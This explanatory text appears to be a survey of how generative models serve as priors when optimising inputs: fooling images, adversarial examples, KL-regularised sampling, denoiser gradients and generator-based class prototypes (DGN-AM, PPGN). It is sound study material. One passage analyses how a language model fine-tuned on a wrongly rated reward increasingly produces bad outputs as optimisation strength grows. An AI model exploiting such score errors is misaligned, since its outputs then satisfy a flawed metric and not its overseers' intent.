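# Generative models as priors for optimising inputs, prototypes and plans

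## What happens when an input is optimised for its score alone?

A trained neural network is a fixed function that turns one list of numbers into another. Training adjusts the network's parameters to fit the data, whereas input optimisation keeps the parameters fixed and changes the input to make a chosen output as large as possible. Researchers have used it to visualise what a network responds to and to search for inputs that make a network fail. In a system that acts, the same kind of search can choose a sequence of actions with a high predicted reward. In each case, the score, written f, is the number that the search maximises.

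Optimising an input for its score alone usually produces one that scores very highly but looks like nothing real. One remedy is to restrict the search to outputs that a generative model can produce, or to which it assigns a high probability. A generative model is trained to produce new samples that resemble its training data. Here it serves as a prior, the general name for anything that favours plausible outputs before the score is considered. The problem is easiest to see in image classifiers, where researchers first ran the search without a prior.

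### A class output and its gradient

An image classifier takes a picture as a grid of numbers and returns one number for each category in its training set. Much of the early work used a network called AlexNet, or close copies of it. These networks accept colour images 227 pixels on a side, which comes to about 155,000 numbers. They have 1,000 outputs, one for each category in ImageNet, a collection of some 1.3 million labelled photographs. The number for a category is its class output, and a large value for "ostrich" counts in favour of the label "ostrich". A final operation, the softmax, converts the thousand class outputs into probabilities that sum to one. For a category c with class output S_c, the probability is

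P_c = exp(S_c) / Σ_k exp(S_k).

The gradient of one class output, f, with respect to the input is a list of 155,000 derivatives, one for each number in the image. Each derivative measures how much f would rise if that number went up slightly. Backpropagation, which is also used to compute parameter changes during training, computes the whole list in one backward pass through the network.

Activation maximisation follows that gradient uphill. Erhan, Bengio and others introduced it in 2009, by the account of Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019), in *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, a survey of the methods that followed. Qin, Yu and colleagues (2018), in *How Convolutional Neural Networks See the World*, divide the plain version into four steps, roughly these:

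1. Fill an image x with random pixel values.
2. Run x through the frozen network and backpropagate from the chosen unit to get the gradient ∂f/∂x.
3. Move every pixel a small way in the direction that raises f: x ← x + η · ∂f/∂x, where η is the step size.
4. Go back to step 2 with the new image, and stop when f passes a threshold or a set number of steps has gone by.

The chosen unit can be a class output or any neuron inside the network.

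Even the choice of f takes some care. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) extended the method to ImageNet classifiers. They maximised the raw class output S_c rather than the softmax probability P_c, because a search can raise P_c just by lowering the other 999 outputs. They also tried P_c and got less striking pictures. But an image optimised for the raw "hartebeest" output is likely to excite the "impala" output too, since the two antelopes look alike, and "hartebeest" may not end up the higher of the two. In their survey, Nguyen and colleagues therefore prefer the softmax, or its logarithm, when the aim is to show what distinguishes one unit from the others.

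### Near-certain labels on unrecognisable images

The plain search does raise f. When it optimises an image for the "bell pepper" output of an AlexNet copy, the classifier labels the result "bell pepper", but a person would take it for fine-grained noise. In *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization*, Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2015) described such images as a collection of "hacks": extreme pixel values, regular high-frequency patterns, and copies of common motifs with no overall arrangement.

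A fooling image is an unrecognisable image that a classifier labels with high confidence. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune introduced the term in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (2014). In one experiment, they started from the average ImageNet picture plus a little noise, followed the gradient of a single class probability, and stopped when the network's confidence reached 99.99%. The resulting images were mostly unrecognisable, so the search could reach that confidence without passing through anything that looked like the class. The experiment doesn't show how much higher confidence could go, because 99.99% was the stopping rule.

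Most of their fooling images came from an evolutionary search that used no gradient. It mutated pictures at random and kept whichever scored higher. Mutating raw pixels mostly failed on ImageNet, but the search did much better with an encoding that favours symmetry and repetition. Users of a website called Picbreeder, where people do the selecting, had already used that encoding to breed pictures that both humans and the classifier could name. The search could therefore have produced recognisable images, but selecting on the score alone did not lead to them.

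A search can also start from a real photograph and stay close to it. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, looked for the smallest change r to an image x that would make the classifier output a wrong label l of their choosing:

minimise ‖r‖ subject to (label of x + r) = l, with every pixel of x + r still in its legal range.

The exact problem is hard, so they approximated it with a standard gradient-based optimiser. They found such an adversarial input for every sample they tried, in every network. In 64 randomly chosen examples for AlexNet, the average distortion was 0.006508. If distortion here means the root-mean-square change per pixel on a scale from 0 to 1, as it does elsewhere in the paper, the typical change is less than two steps on the usual 0–255 brightness scale. The network classified all the altered photographs in their illustration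 as "ostrich".

Adversarial changes lower accuracy because of their direction rather than their size. On handwritten digits, Szegedy and colleagues added random noise so heavy that the digits were hardly readable, and the classifier still got 51% of them right. Adversarial changes about a sixteenth as large brought accuracy to zero. A rough calculation helps explain the gap. If f were exactly linear in AlexNet's 155,000 inputs near some photograph, with slopes of equal size m and mixed signs, shifting each input by 0.0065 in whichever direction raises f would increase f by 0.0065 × 155,000 × m, or about 1,000m. If each input were instead shifted by the same amount in a random direction, the contributions would mostly cancel, leaving a typical change of 0.0065 × √155,000 × m, or about 2.6m.

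Real networks are only approximately linear over short distances, but Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy argued along these lines in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), and noted that plain linear classifiers have the same weakness. Szegedy and colleagues had earlier guessed that adversarial inputs are so improbable that test data never contain them, yet so dense that one lies near almost every test image. They said they had no deep understanding of this. Work on the question continues, judging by the title of *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026).

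### Why nothing stops the search

A classifier's training loss depends only on its outputs for the training images. Real images lie near a thin region of the space of possible pixel grids, called the data manifold, and almost all other grids look like random noise. The classifier still produces an output for these grids. Mahendran and Vedaldi (2015), in *Visualizing deep convolutional neural networks using natural pre-images*, called such models essentially "unspecified" outside the natural images used to train them.

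Nguyen and colleagues (2014) describe this in terms of probability. A classifier estimates p(y|x), the probability of a label y given an image x. To do this, it divides the whole input space into regions, and the region for "starfish" can be far larger than the part that photographs of starfish occupy. A synthetic image far from the region's boundaries gets a confident label, however far it is from every real starfish. The classifier does not estimate p(x), the probability of encountering such an image at all.

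To score highly as a starfish, an image needs only the features that distinguish starfish from the other 999 categories. In one evolved image, the blue of water and the orange of the animal were enough. Repetition also helps. When the experimenters removed extra copies of a repeated motif, confidence dropped slightly in many cases.

A classifier's outputs can be unreliable on ordinary images as well as synthetic ones. Yosinski and colleagues pointed a webcam at ordinary scenes that contained none of the classifier's 1,000 categories. They expected the probabilities for every category to stay low and steady, but camera noise alone shifted them noticeably.

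Nguyen and colleagues tried training the classifier on its mistakes by adding an extra class for fooling images and retraining. On handwritten digits, fifteen rounds of this made no difference, and evolution still found new images that the classifier labelled with 99.99% confidence. On ImageNet, a single round cut the median confidence for newly evolved images from 88.1% to 11.7%, but the retrained network also put 45 of 70 recognisable Picbreeder images into the new class. It had learned the general look of one image encoding, so the result doesn't show how it would respond to fooling images made another way.

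### Hand-made priors

The alternative is to leave the classifier alone and change the search. Researchers either maximised f(x) − R(x), where R(x) is a penalty for unnatural images, or cleaned up the image slightly after every step. Between about 2013 and 2016 they tried a series of such rules, each meant to correct a visible defect.

Simonyan and colleagues used L2 decay, a penalty proportional to the sum of the squared pixel values, measured from the average image. This keeps a few extreme pixels from dominating, and parts of dog faces, fox ears and cup handles became visible. L2 decay doesn't specifically penalise fine-grained noise, since a checkerboard gets the same penalty as a smooth pattern of the same overall strength. Yosinski and colleagues therefore also blurred the image every few steps, which removes both the noise and the sharp edges. Total variation, the main penalty in Mahendran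 and Vedaldi's work on activation maximisation, adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels. Keeping that sum small removes speckle while leaving real edges fairly sharp.

A team at Google developed jitter, in which the optimiser works on a canvas somewhat larger than the network's input and feeds the network a randomly shifted window of it at each step. A pattern therefore has to keep scoring well when it moves. This makes the images sharper, but their colours are still strange.

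Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016), in *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, compared these rules side by side and found that all of them produced recognisable fragments that were repeated across the picture and never joined up. A search for "ostrich" gave several heads and no bodies. They attribute this to the gradient, which at each step both strengthens the ostriches already in the picture and adds new bits of ostrich elsewhere. The gradient combines both kinds of change in one list of numbers, and the penalties cannot separate them. L2 decay acts on each pixel separately and total variation compares adjacent pixels, so neither includes a term for the number of heads an ostrich has.

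Their own remedy was to start the search from a blurry mean image instead of from noise. They grouped the training images of a class by the network's internal response to them, then averaged the 15 images nearest the centre of each group. For bell peppers, this gave one picture of a red pepper, another of green peppers on the plant, and so on, where earlier methods had combined every kind in one image. Colours and layout improved a good deal. They suggested that this was probably because the mean image starts the search near the data manifold, with the broad composition already in place. Repeated fragments still appeared, though fewer, and in a later survey they still saw a large gap in realism between the best of these images and photographs.

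In the 2014 experiments, adding a penalty made gradient-ascent images more recognisable but slightly lowered the classifier's confidence. The drop could be larger when optimisation started from a mean image. Some images optimised for "grocery store" showed rows of produce, which the classifier labelled "custard apple" or "fig" first and "grocery store" second.

### Models that learn what images look like

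Each of these penalties is a hand-written rule, and nobody knows how to write a rule that describes a whole ostrich. A model trained on real images might learn one. Nguyen and colleagues noted in 2014 that a model that estimates p(x) could flag fooling images as improbable, but they did not test the idea because the generative models of the day could not handle images as large and varied as ImageNet's. Later models could, and most of them belong to one of a few families.

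An autoencoder is a pair of networks trained together. The encoder compresses an image into a short vector of numbers, the code z, and the decoder reconstructs the image from z as closely as possible. The decoder alone is a generator G, a network that turns a code into an image. In the variational autoencoder, a common variant, training also arranges the codes so that a randomly drawn z tends to decode to a plausible image.

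A generative adversarial network (GAN) consists of two networks trained against each other. The generator turns random codes into images, while the discriminator learns to tell those images from real ones. The generator learns to produce images that the discriminator classifies as real.

A diffusion model is trained on real images with varying amounts of noise mixed in, and learns to estimate the noise. To make a new image, it starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time over many steps. The starting noise usually has as many numbers as the finished output, so it is not a short code like the one G takes.

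The range of the generator G is the set of all images it can produce. One generator in Nguyen and colleagues' survey turns a code of 4,096 numbers into an image of about 155,000, so its range is a very small part of the space of possible images. A search that can change only the code z can't reach images outside that range, however high they score.

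## How does a generative model keep an optimiser to plausible outputs?

A search confined to a generator's range can still pick the strangest output in that range. The search can also use the generative model's information about which outputs are common and which are rare, either by adding a likelihood term to the score or by sampling instead of maximising. Practical methods often combine these approaches, but they exclude different kinds of output.

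### Code search, a likelihood term, and sampling

Code search changes only the code:

maximise f(G(z)) over z.

Each step passes the code z through the generator to get an output x = G(z), scores x with the scoring network to get f(x), and backpropagates through both networks. By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to z is Jᵀ∇f(x), where J is the matrix of derivatives of x with respect to z. Multiplying by Jᵀ removes any part of ∇f(x) that is perpendicular to every direction in which a small change to z can move x. If G can't produce fine-grained noise, the part of the gradient that would add such noise has no effect.

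The likelihood term adds the log of the model's probability density p(x):

maximise βf(x) + log p(x).

The optimisation strength β sets the weight of the score. At β = 0 the result is the most likely output, and as β grows the score comes to dominate. The hand-made penalties fit the same formula. Nguyen, Clune and colleagues (2016) point out in *Plug & Play Generative Networks* that L2 decay, for example, amounts to assuming that pixel values follow a normal distribution. They treat the plain search, which produces fooling images, as the same formula without the p(x) term.

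A search can combine the two methods by maximising βf(G(z)) + log p(z). Training usually draws the codes z from a standard normal distribution, in which each number has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so log p(z) is −‖z‖²/2 plus a constant.

Sampling drops the maximisation and draws outputs at random from

q*(x) = p(x) exp(βf(x)) / Z,

where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. An output that scores one unit higher than another gains a factor of e^β in relative probability, about 2.7 at β = 1 and 22,000 at β = 10. If p(x) is zero, q*(x) is zero as well, whatever the score. The logarithm of q* is βf + log p minus a constant, so the likelihood-term search finds the peak of the distribution from which sampling draws.

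### Why multiply by exp(βf)?

The exponential looks arbitrary, but it follows from a simple trade-off. Suppose we may choose any distribution q over outputs. We want a high average score, and we pay for departing from p. The KL divergence measures the departure:

KL(q‖p) = E_q[log q(x) − log p(x)],

where E_q is the average over outputs drawn from q. It is zero when q and p are the same and positive otherwise. The objective is then

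maximise E_q[f] − (1/β) KL(q‖p).

To solve it, take logs in the definition of q* and rearrange:

f(x) = (1/β) [log q*(x) − log p(x) + log Z].

Substituting this for f in the objective cancels the log p terms and leaves

E_q[f] − (1/β) KL(q‖p) = (1/β) log Z − (1/β) KL(q‖q*).

Only the last term depends on q. It reaches its maximum of zero only when q = q*, so q* is the unique best choice and (1/β) log Z is the best achievable value.

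*How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) uses this result to model the fine-tuning of a language model on a reward. In physics, q* is called the Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets q* as an updated belief about outputs, with p as the prior belief and exp(reward) as the evidence. For example, if f is log p(y|x), a classifier's log-probability for a label y, and β = 1, then q* is p(x)p(y|x)/p(y), which by Bayes' rule is the distribution of images with that label.

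Z, the average of exp(βf) over the model's samples, must be finite. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) notes that this is guaranteed when the score has an upper bound. Without one, Z can be infinite, as an example below shows.

Even when q* exists, the prior's protection weakens quickly as β grows. Dandapanthula and colleagues analyse a stylised model that rarely produces bad outputs, paired with a score that wrongly rates those outputs above good ones. If 1% of outputs are bad and the score rates them one unit above good ones, the odds of a bad output under q* are (0.01/0.99) · e^β. Bad outputs then make up half of all samples at β ≈ 4.6 and 99.6% at β = 10, even though the generative model is exactly right and only the score is wrong.

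### A worked example

Two dimensions are enough to show how the devices differ. Let every data point have the form (z, 0), with z drawn from a standard normal distribution. The first coordinate varies and the second is always zero, so the data manifold is the horizontal axis. Let the score be

f(x) = x₁ + 10·x₂.

The large slope along x₂ represents whatever a network happens to compute away from its training data. Since x₂ is zero in every training example, a slope of 10 fits the data as well as a slope of 0 or −3.

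Unconstrained ascent follows the gradient (1, 10), so it moves ten units off the data for each unit it moves along them. After moving one unit along the data, it reaches (1, 10) with a score of 101, and only 1 of those 101 points comes from the direction in which the data vary.

Now search the codes of a perfect generator, G(z) = (z, 0). The score becomes f(G(z)) = z, and the slope along x₂ no longer matters. But z itself can rise forever, so code search alone has no maximum here. Adding the likelihood term gives

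βz − z²/2,

whose derivative, β − z, is zero at z = β. At β = 10 the search returns (10, 0). That output is in the range of a perfect generator and on the data manifold, and it lies ten standard deviations from the mean. A random code exceeds 10 with a probability of about 8 in 10²⁴. Being in the range is therefore a much weaker property than being likely.

Sampling doesn't keep outputs plausible unless someone chooses a small β. Multiplying the standard normal density by exp(βz) shifts its mean to β and doesn't change its width, so samples at β = 10 cluster around 10. The average score is β and the KL divergence is β²/2, which is 50 at β = 10. The objective is then β − β/2 = β/2, which matches (1/β) log Z because Z = exp(β²/2).

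A small β is safe only if the generator is accurate. Suppose training has left a slight curve in it:

G(z) = (z, 0.1z²).

About 68% of random codes lie between −1 and 1, and for these the second coordinate is off by less than 0.1. Someone checking ordinary samples might well accept this generator. The score, however, is now z + z², because the slope of 10 magnifies the error. The search maximises

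β(z + z²) − z²/2.

Setting the derivative to zero gives z = β/(1 − 2β), provided that β is below 0.5.

| β | Best z, perfect generator | Best z, flawed generator | Score at flawed optimum | Part of that score due to the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 0.40 | 0.40 | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.45 | 0.45 | 4.5 | 24.75 | 20.25 |
| 0.49 | 0.49 | 24.5 | 624.75 | 600.25 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | no maximum | – | – |

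At β = 0.25, the generator's error has little effect. At β = 0.45, the search settles on a code so extreme that only about 3 in a million random draws exceed it, and the error accounts for four-fifths of the score. From β = 0.5 on, the search never stops, because the score rises at least as fast as the likelihood falls. Sampling also fails from there, because the average of exp(βf) becomes infinite.

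Pixel values have limits, so an image search will not run to infinity, but the same mechanism applies. An optimiser selects codes by their score, so it favours codes where the generator's errors raise the score. These errors are also likely to be larger at rare codes, because training seldom draws them and so does little to correct their outputs. A generator's average error on random samples can therefore badly understate its error at the codes an optimiser selects.

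### Getting the gradient from a denoiser

The density of z was known in the example, but nobody can write down p(x) for photographs. Gradient ascent needs only ∇log p(x), the direction in which the log-density rises fastest, and a network trained to remove noise can estimate it.

Take a clean image u and add normal noise of standard deviation σ to every pixel to get x. A denoiser D receives x and learns to output u with the smallest possible squared error. The best possible D outputs the average of all the clean images that could have produced x, weighted by their probability given x. Kadkhodaie and Simoncelli (2020), in *Solving Linear Inverse Problems Using the Prior Implicit in a Denoiser*, derive the link to the density in a few lines and credit it to a 1961 result by Miyasawa. If g is the density of the noise, noisy images have the density

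p_σ(x) = ∫ g(x − u) p(u) du.

Differentiating g(x − u) with respect to x multiplies it by (u − x)/σ², so

∇p_σ(x) = (1/σ²) ∫ (u − x) g(x − u) p(u) du.

Now divide both sides by p_σ(x). The left side becomes ∇log p_σ(x). The integral on the right becomes the average of u − x over the clean images that could lie behind x, which is D(x) − x. Therefore

∇log p_σ(x) = (D(x) − x)/σ².

*The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) calls the same relation Tweedie's formula. This means that a denoiser's correction points in the direction of increasing probability. Yun, Belsten and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a mechanistic understanding of inference in visual cortex and diffusion models*, illustrate this with a clean picture of scattered line segments, some of which form hidden contours. A diffusion model's denoiser produced an output with a higher estimated likelihood than the original picture. Kadkhodaie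 and Simoncelli repeated small denoising steps from a random start. When they added no fresh noise, the process typically settled in under 40 steps on a patch with image-like structure.

The formula gives the gradient for noisy images, whose density is a blurred version of the density of clean ones. Alain and Bengio (2012) proved in *What Regularized Auto-Encoders Learn from the Data Generating Distribution* that for smooth densities (D(x) − x)/σ² approaches ∇log p(x) as σ shrinks to zero. At any fixed σ, the formula only approximates ∇log p(x) because of the blur.

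The worked example shows how large that effect can be. With σ = 0.1, the ideal denoiser shrinks x₁ by about 1% and sets x₂ to zero. At the point (3, 0.5) it outputs (2.97, 0), and the formula gives a gradient of about (−2.97, −50), which is a strong pull back towards the data. Yet a search that balances this pull against the gradient of βf at β = 10 stops at (10.1, 1), a full unit off the data manifold, because the blurred density gives some probability to points off the line. At σ = 0.01 the search stops only 0.01 off. But training at such low noise supplies examples only very close to the data, so the denoiser is untested further out. Diffusion models deal with this by starting at high noise and working down to low.

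A trained denoiser only approximates the ideal one. If D(x) − x were proportional to the gradient of some function, its matrix of derivatives would be symmetric. *Small, Bias-Free, Blind and Convolutional Denoiser* (2026) reports that the asymmetry of one compact network was about 2,400 times that of a simple symmetric blur. For that network, D(x) − x is not the gradient of any log-density, so convergence guarantees that assume one don't apply. The corrections may still be useful locally, but a search that adds them to the gradient of βf may not be climbing any fixed objective.

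### The most likely output need not be typical

It seems natural that the output with the highest p(x) should be the most representative one. In high dimensions this is usually false.

A biased coin that lands heads 60% of the time shows why. The most likely sequence of 100 tosses is all heads, but almost nobody would see it. Any particular sequence with 60 heads is about ten million times less likely, but there are more than 10²⁸ such sequences.

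Normal codes behave in the same way. For a code of 512 numbers, the density is highest at zero. But each number contributes 1 on average to the squared length of a random code, so the average squared length is 512, and almost all codes have a length close to √512 ≈ 22.6. Very little volume lies near zero, so almost no codes fall there despite the high density. The likelihood term −‖z‖²/2 is still 256 higher at zero than at a typical code, so it pulls a search towards codes the generator almost never draws.

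Maximising and sampling produce different codes. Suppose the score is the first of the code's 512 numbers and β = 3. Maximising gives the code (3, 0, 0, …, 0), which has length 3. Sampling moves the average of the first number to 3 and lets the other 511 vary as usual, which gives codes of length about 22.8. Both raise the score by the same amount on average, but only the samples resemble the codes on which the generator trained.

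In *Diffusion Models as Cartoonists*, Karczewski, Heinonen and Garg (2024) demonstrated this mismatch for images with a sampler that steers diffusion models towards high-density images. The results were blank, cartoon-like or blurry, depending on the noise level at which the steering began, although the training data contained no cartoons. Blurring a photograph of a face always raised its likelihood, and stronger blurring raised it more. Images that contained less information, as measured by compressed file size, had higher likelihoods, with a correlation of 97%.

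*Understanding the (un)interpretability of natural image distributions using generative models* (2019) reports something similar for real images ranked by a learned density. The most likely handwritten digits were all 1s, which are mostly black background. The most likely aeroplane pictures showed a very small aeroplane on a plain blue background. A large weight on log p(x) could therefore make a prototype less clear, since it favours images in which the object hardly appears.

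One response is to penalise atypical codes instead of improbable ones. *StressDream* (Seo, Veer and colleagues, 2026) optimises the starting noise of diffusion models that generate video of what a robot's actions may lead to. This noise is the code, and its typical length is about √D, where D is here the number of dimensions. D can be about a million, which gives a typical length of about 1,000. *StressDream* penalises the squared difference between the code's actual length and √D, so it penalises codes near zero as well as codes that are too long.

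A code can have the right length and still be atypical. A code of a million 1s has exactly the right length, and so does one with a single entry of 1,000 and zeros elsewhere, but random draws look like neither. (*Bayesian inference* (2024) checked 100,000 random vectors with only 30 dimensions and found none close to a coordinate axis.) Seo and colleagues therefore add penalties for correlations between entries and for an uneven frequency spectrum. Each penalty tests only one statistic, so an optimiser might still find atypical codes that pass every test. Sampling from q* makes such penalties unnecessary if the sampler is accurate.

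### The precedent from image recovery

Code search had a separate and better-understood use in recovering an image from incomplete measurements. A scanner may record far fewer numbers than the image has pixels, so infinitely many images fit the measurements, and the recovery method needs an assumption that favours plausible ones. The traditional assumption is sparsity, which means that in a suitable representation most of the image's numbers are close to zero. *Compressed Sensing using Generative Models* (Bora, Jalal and colleagues, 2017) instead assumes that the image is close to one that a generator can produce.

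Let x* be the true image, A a matrix that turns an image into a short list of measurements, and b = Ax* + η the recorded list, with noise η. Their method runs gradient descent on the code to minimise

‖A·G(z) − b‖² + λ‖z‖².

The first term is code search with f(x) = −‖Ax − b‖². The second is the likelihood term for a normally distributed code, where λ plays a similar role to 1/β.

They also proved a guarantee. Let the generator be a network of d layers with a standard piecewise-linear activation, codes of k numbers and outputs of n numbers. Take a number of random measurements proportional to k·d·log n. If the search, run without the λ term, finds a code ẑ whose mismatch ‖A·G(ẑ) − b‖ is within ε of the smallest possible, then with high probability

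‖G(ẑ) − x*‖ ≤ 6 · min_z ‖G(z) − x*‖ + 3‖η‖ + 2ε.

The first term on the right is six times the distance from the true image to the nearest output of the generator. The other two cover measurement noise and imperfect optimisation. The proof relies on the random matrix A giving clearly different measurements for any two clearly different outputs. An output whose measurements match the recorded ones must then be close to the output nearest the true image.

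The generator helps most when measurements are scarce. On handwritten digits of 784 pixels, a generator with codes of 20 numbers was as accurate with 25 measurements as Lasso, a standard method based on sparsity, was with 400. But the generator's accuracy stopped improving after about 100 measurements, and Lasso overtook it after more than 500. The pattern was the same for photographs of faces with 12,288 values each, where Lasso was ahead beyond 5,000 measurements.

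Bora and colleagues traced the remaining error to the limited set of images the generator could produce. When the true image was itself a generator output, they recovered it almost perfectly from very few measurements. When they instead supplied every pixel of a real face and searched for the closest output, the error was still 0.020 per pixel, compared with 0.028 from 500 measurements. By this estimate, most of the 0.028 arose because the generator could not reproduce real faces exactly. The estimate assumes that gradient descent finds nearly the best code for real faces too, which they had checked only for generated ones.

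The recovery guarantee doesn't extend to maximising an arbitrary score. In recovery, the highest possible score is a perfect match with the record, and a score near that maximum implies closeness to a real image. A high output for a class implies no such closeness, as fooling images show. The flawed generator from the worked example therefore does limited harm in recovery. If the true point is (3, 0) and every coordinate is measured, the generator's closest output is about (2.63, 0.69), an error of 0.78. When the same generator was used to maximise f = x₁ + 10·x₂, the search moved away without limit.

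The same difference matters when the result is allowed to fall outside the generator's range. *Modeling Sparse Deviations for Compressed Sensing using Generative Models* (Dhar, Grover and Ermon, 2018) let the recovered image differ from the generator's output in a few places, which made recovery more accurate. In recovery, the measurements limit these deviations. A search that maximised f with the same freedom could move along x₂, where each unit of deviation adds 10 to the score.

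## How do generator networks produce class-prototypical images?

A prototype image is a synthetic image meant to show what a network treats as typical of a class or unit. Prototypes made with hand-designed penalties were full of repeated fragments. In *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks*, Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2016) replaced the penalties with a search over the input codes of a generator network, a method they called deep generator network activation maximisation (DGN-AM). Many of their prototypes showed one whole object, such as a table lamp with a shade and a base.

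### Running a classifier backwards

The generator came from earlier work by Alexey Dosovitskiy and Thomas Brox, who trained networks to reconstruct an image from a classifier's internal activity. The classifier here was CaffeNet, a close copy of AlexNet with eight layers. The first five layers are convolutional, so each of their units responds to a patch of the image. The last three, called fc6, fc7 and fc8, are fully connected, so each unit can respond to the whole image. Layer fc8 has 1,000 outputs, one for each class.

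CaffeNet cut off after fc6 is an encoder E that turns an image into 4,096 numbers. The generator G takes those numbers as its code and has to rebuild the image. Its training loss has three parts, which in outline are

‖x̂ − x‖² + ‖C(x̂) − C(x)‖² − log D(x̂), with x̂ = G(E(x)).

The first part compares the rebuilt image with the original pixel by pixel. The second compares their features in C, which is CaffeNet up to the end of its convolutional layers. In the third, D is a discriminator's estimate of the probability that the rebuilt image is real. Without the third part, the images are blurrier.

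G's training codes all came from real photographs, whereas an ordinary GAN draws them from a fixed distribution. There is therefore no simple way to draw a new code for G, and no density p(z) to use in a likelihood term. For this reason, Nguyen and colleagues describe G as close to a generative model but not a true one.

To make a prototype, they kept both networks frozen and searched for the code that maximises

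f(G(z)) − λ‖z‖, with λ = 0.005.

Each step works like this:

1. Pass the code z through G to get an image, and pass the image through the network under study to get f, the chosen unit's activation.
2. Backpropagate from that unit through the image to the code, and move z a little way uphill.
3. Clip each of the 4,096 numbers to the range from 0 to 3σ, where σ is the standard deviation of that number across the codes of real images. The lower limit is 0 because fc6 never outputs a negative number.

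Clipping improved the images substantially. The search over codes may have no maximum on its own, and such a small λ does little to stop a code from growing. But clipping limits each number in the code separately, so it still allows combinations that no photograph would produce. A NIPS reviewer of *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks* (2016) asked why the method didn't use a generator trained with a prior on its codes, which would have made clipping unnecessary.

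Nguyen and colleagues chose λ, the number of steps and the learning rate by trying random settings and keeping those that gave the best-looking images. They couldn't choose by activation, because they found no correlation between how strongly an image activated a unit and how recognisable it was. Another NIPS reviewer asked why more recognisable images should then count as better evidence about the network.

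### Whole objects and repeated fragments

Dosovitskiy and Brox had also trained generators for other layers of CaffeNet. Codes from convolutional layers 3 and 5 typically produced highly repeated fragments, much as the hand-made penalties had. Codes from fc6 and fc7 produced far more coherent objects, and fc6 produced the best images.

The ranking reverses for reconstructing a photograph, because lower-layer codes keep more detail and their generators rebuild the picture much more accurately. But in reconstruction the code comes from a real photograph, so its values are already consistent with each other, whereas a search has to build the whole code from scratch. With a convolutional code, the search adjusts each patch more or less separately, and nothing controls whether the picture contains one robin or four. A fully connected code carries information about the number, position and size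 of objects, so changing it can alter the whole picture consistently.

A second ostrich head in one corner of the image might raise f, but no number in an fc6 code controls only that corner. Converting the pixel gradient into a gradient with respect to the code therefore removes much of the part that favours adding an isolated head.

Nguyen and colleagues offer the patch explanation as a hypothesis. They also suggest that convolutional codes are harder to search because they contain many more numbers. Their comparison changed both properties at once, so it can't separate their effects.

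### Transfer to other networks

The generator learned from ImageNet photographs, most of which show objects. It still worked well for an AlexNet trained on MIT Places, a collection of 2.5 million pictures of 205 kinds of places. The prototypes included ballrooms, jail cells and picnic areas, none of which had appeared in the generator's training images.

Prototypes were less sharp for a network that classifies videos of 101 human activities and whose image-processing part was a heavily modified CaffeNet. When Nguyen and colleagues synthesised clips of 160 frames for this network, one frame did not lead smoothly into the next, which suggested that the network ignored the order of frames. They then shuffled the frames of a real video and found that the network's classification barely changed, which supported this explanation.

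Changing the architecture reduced the quality of the prototypes more than changing the subject matter did. The 22-layer GoogLeNet and a 50-layer ResNet were trained on ImageNet, as CaffeNet was, but their prototypes were worse. Quality fell as the architecture became less like CaffeNet's, and ResNet's was the least similar. Depth could also be responsible, since the gradient passes through more layers in these networks. A NIPS reviewer objected that users would have to train a new generator for each architecture to get the best results.

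DGN-AM also produced prototypes for units inside CaffeNet. Their colours and textures looked more realistic than those from the earlier method, which started from averaged photographs, but it rendered the faces of people and other animals poorly. A NIPS reviewer found the prototypes for intermediate layers as hard to interpret as before.

### One composition per class

Starting DGN-AM from a different random code usually gives much the same picture. For "cardoon", a thistle-like plant, it produced a close-up against a green background every time, with small changes in the angle or the number of flowers. The nine training photographs that most strongly activate the cardoon output look similar. Cardoon photographs picked at random vary far more.

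This is to be expected of a maximiser, because it moves towards the highest-scoring images, which need not represent the class. To show the range of a class, a method has to move among many good images instead of settling on one.

Nguyen and colleagues tried to achieve this with Plug & Play Generative Networks, or PPGN. They started from Langevin sampling, a random walk in which each step combines a move up the gradient of a log-probability with some noise. With small enough steps and enough time, the walk visits images about as often as their probability warrants. For images x of a class c, the probability is proportional to p(x)p(c|x), which gives the update

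x ← x + ε₁∇log p(x) + ε₂∇log p(c|x) + noise of standard deviation ε₃.

The ε₁ step moves the image towards realistic images of any class. The ε₂ step raises the classifier's log-probability for class c. The noise keeps the process from settling on a single image.

Earlier methods are special cases of this update. The plain search has (ε₁, ε₂, ε₃) = (0, 1, 0), and L2 decay has (λ, 1, 0). DGN-AM uses the same settings as L2 decay but applies them to the code. None of these methods adds noise, so variety can come only from the starting point.

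The formula also uses the logarithm of the softmax probability P_c, not P_c itself. Since ∇P_c = P_c∇log P_c, the gradient of P_c almost vanishes when the class starts out improbable, while the gradient of log P_c does not. This may explain why Simonyan and colleagues got weaker images when they maximised P_c.

### What each version of PPGN changed

The versions differ mainly in where the prior step comes from. A denoiser's correction approximates ∇log p, so Nguyen and colleagues tried several denoisers.

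| Method | What the search changes | Source of the prior step | (ε₁, ε₂, ε₃) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPGN-x | Pixels | Denoiser for images | (1, 10⁵, 25.6) | Blurry images that barely change over hundreds of steps |
| DGN-AM | Code | Weak pull towards zero | (λ, 1, 0) | Realistic images with one composition |
| PPGN-h | Code | Denoiser for codes | (10⁻⁵, 1, 10⁻⁵) | Much like DGN-AM |
| Joint PPGN-h | Code | Generator and encoder, with noise in training | (10⁻⁵, 1, noise at three layers) | Better images and much more variety |
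| Noiseless Joint PPGN-h | Code | Generator and encoder, without noise in training | (10⁻⁵, 1, 10⁻¹⁷) | Best images, with slightly slower movement between them |

PPGN-h needed a separate network to learn the distribution of fc6 codes directly. Nguyen and colleagues suspect that it learned this distribution poorly. The joint versions instead send the code through an image and back. G turns the code z into an image, the encoder E turns that image into a new code, and the prior step moves z a little way towards it:

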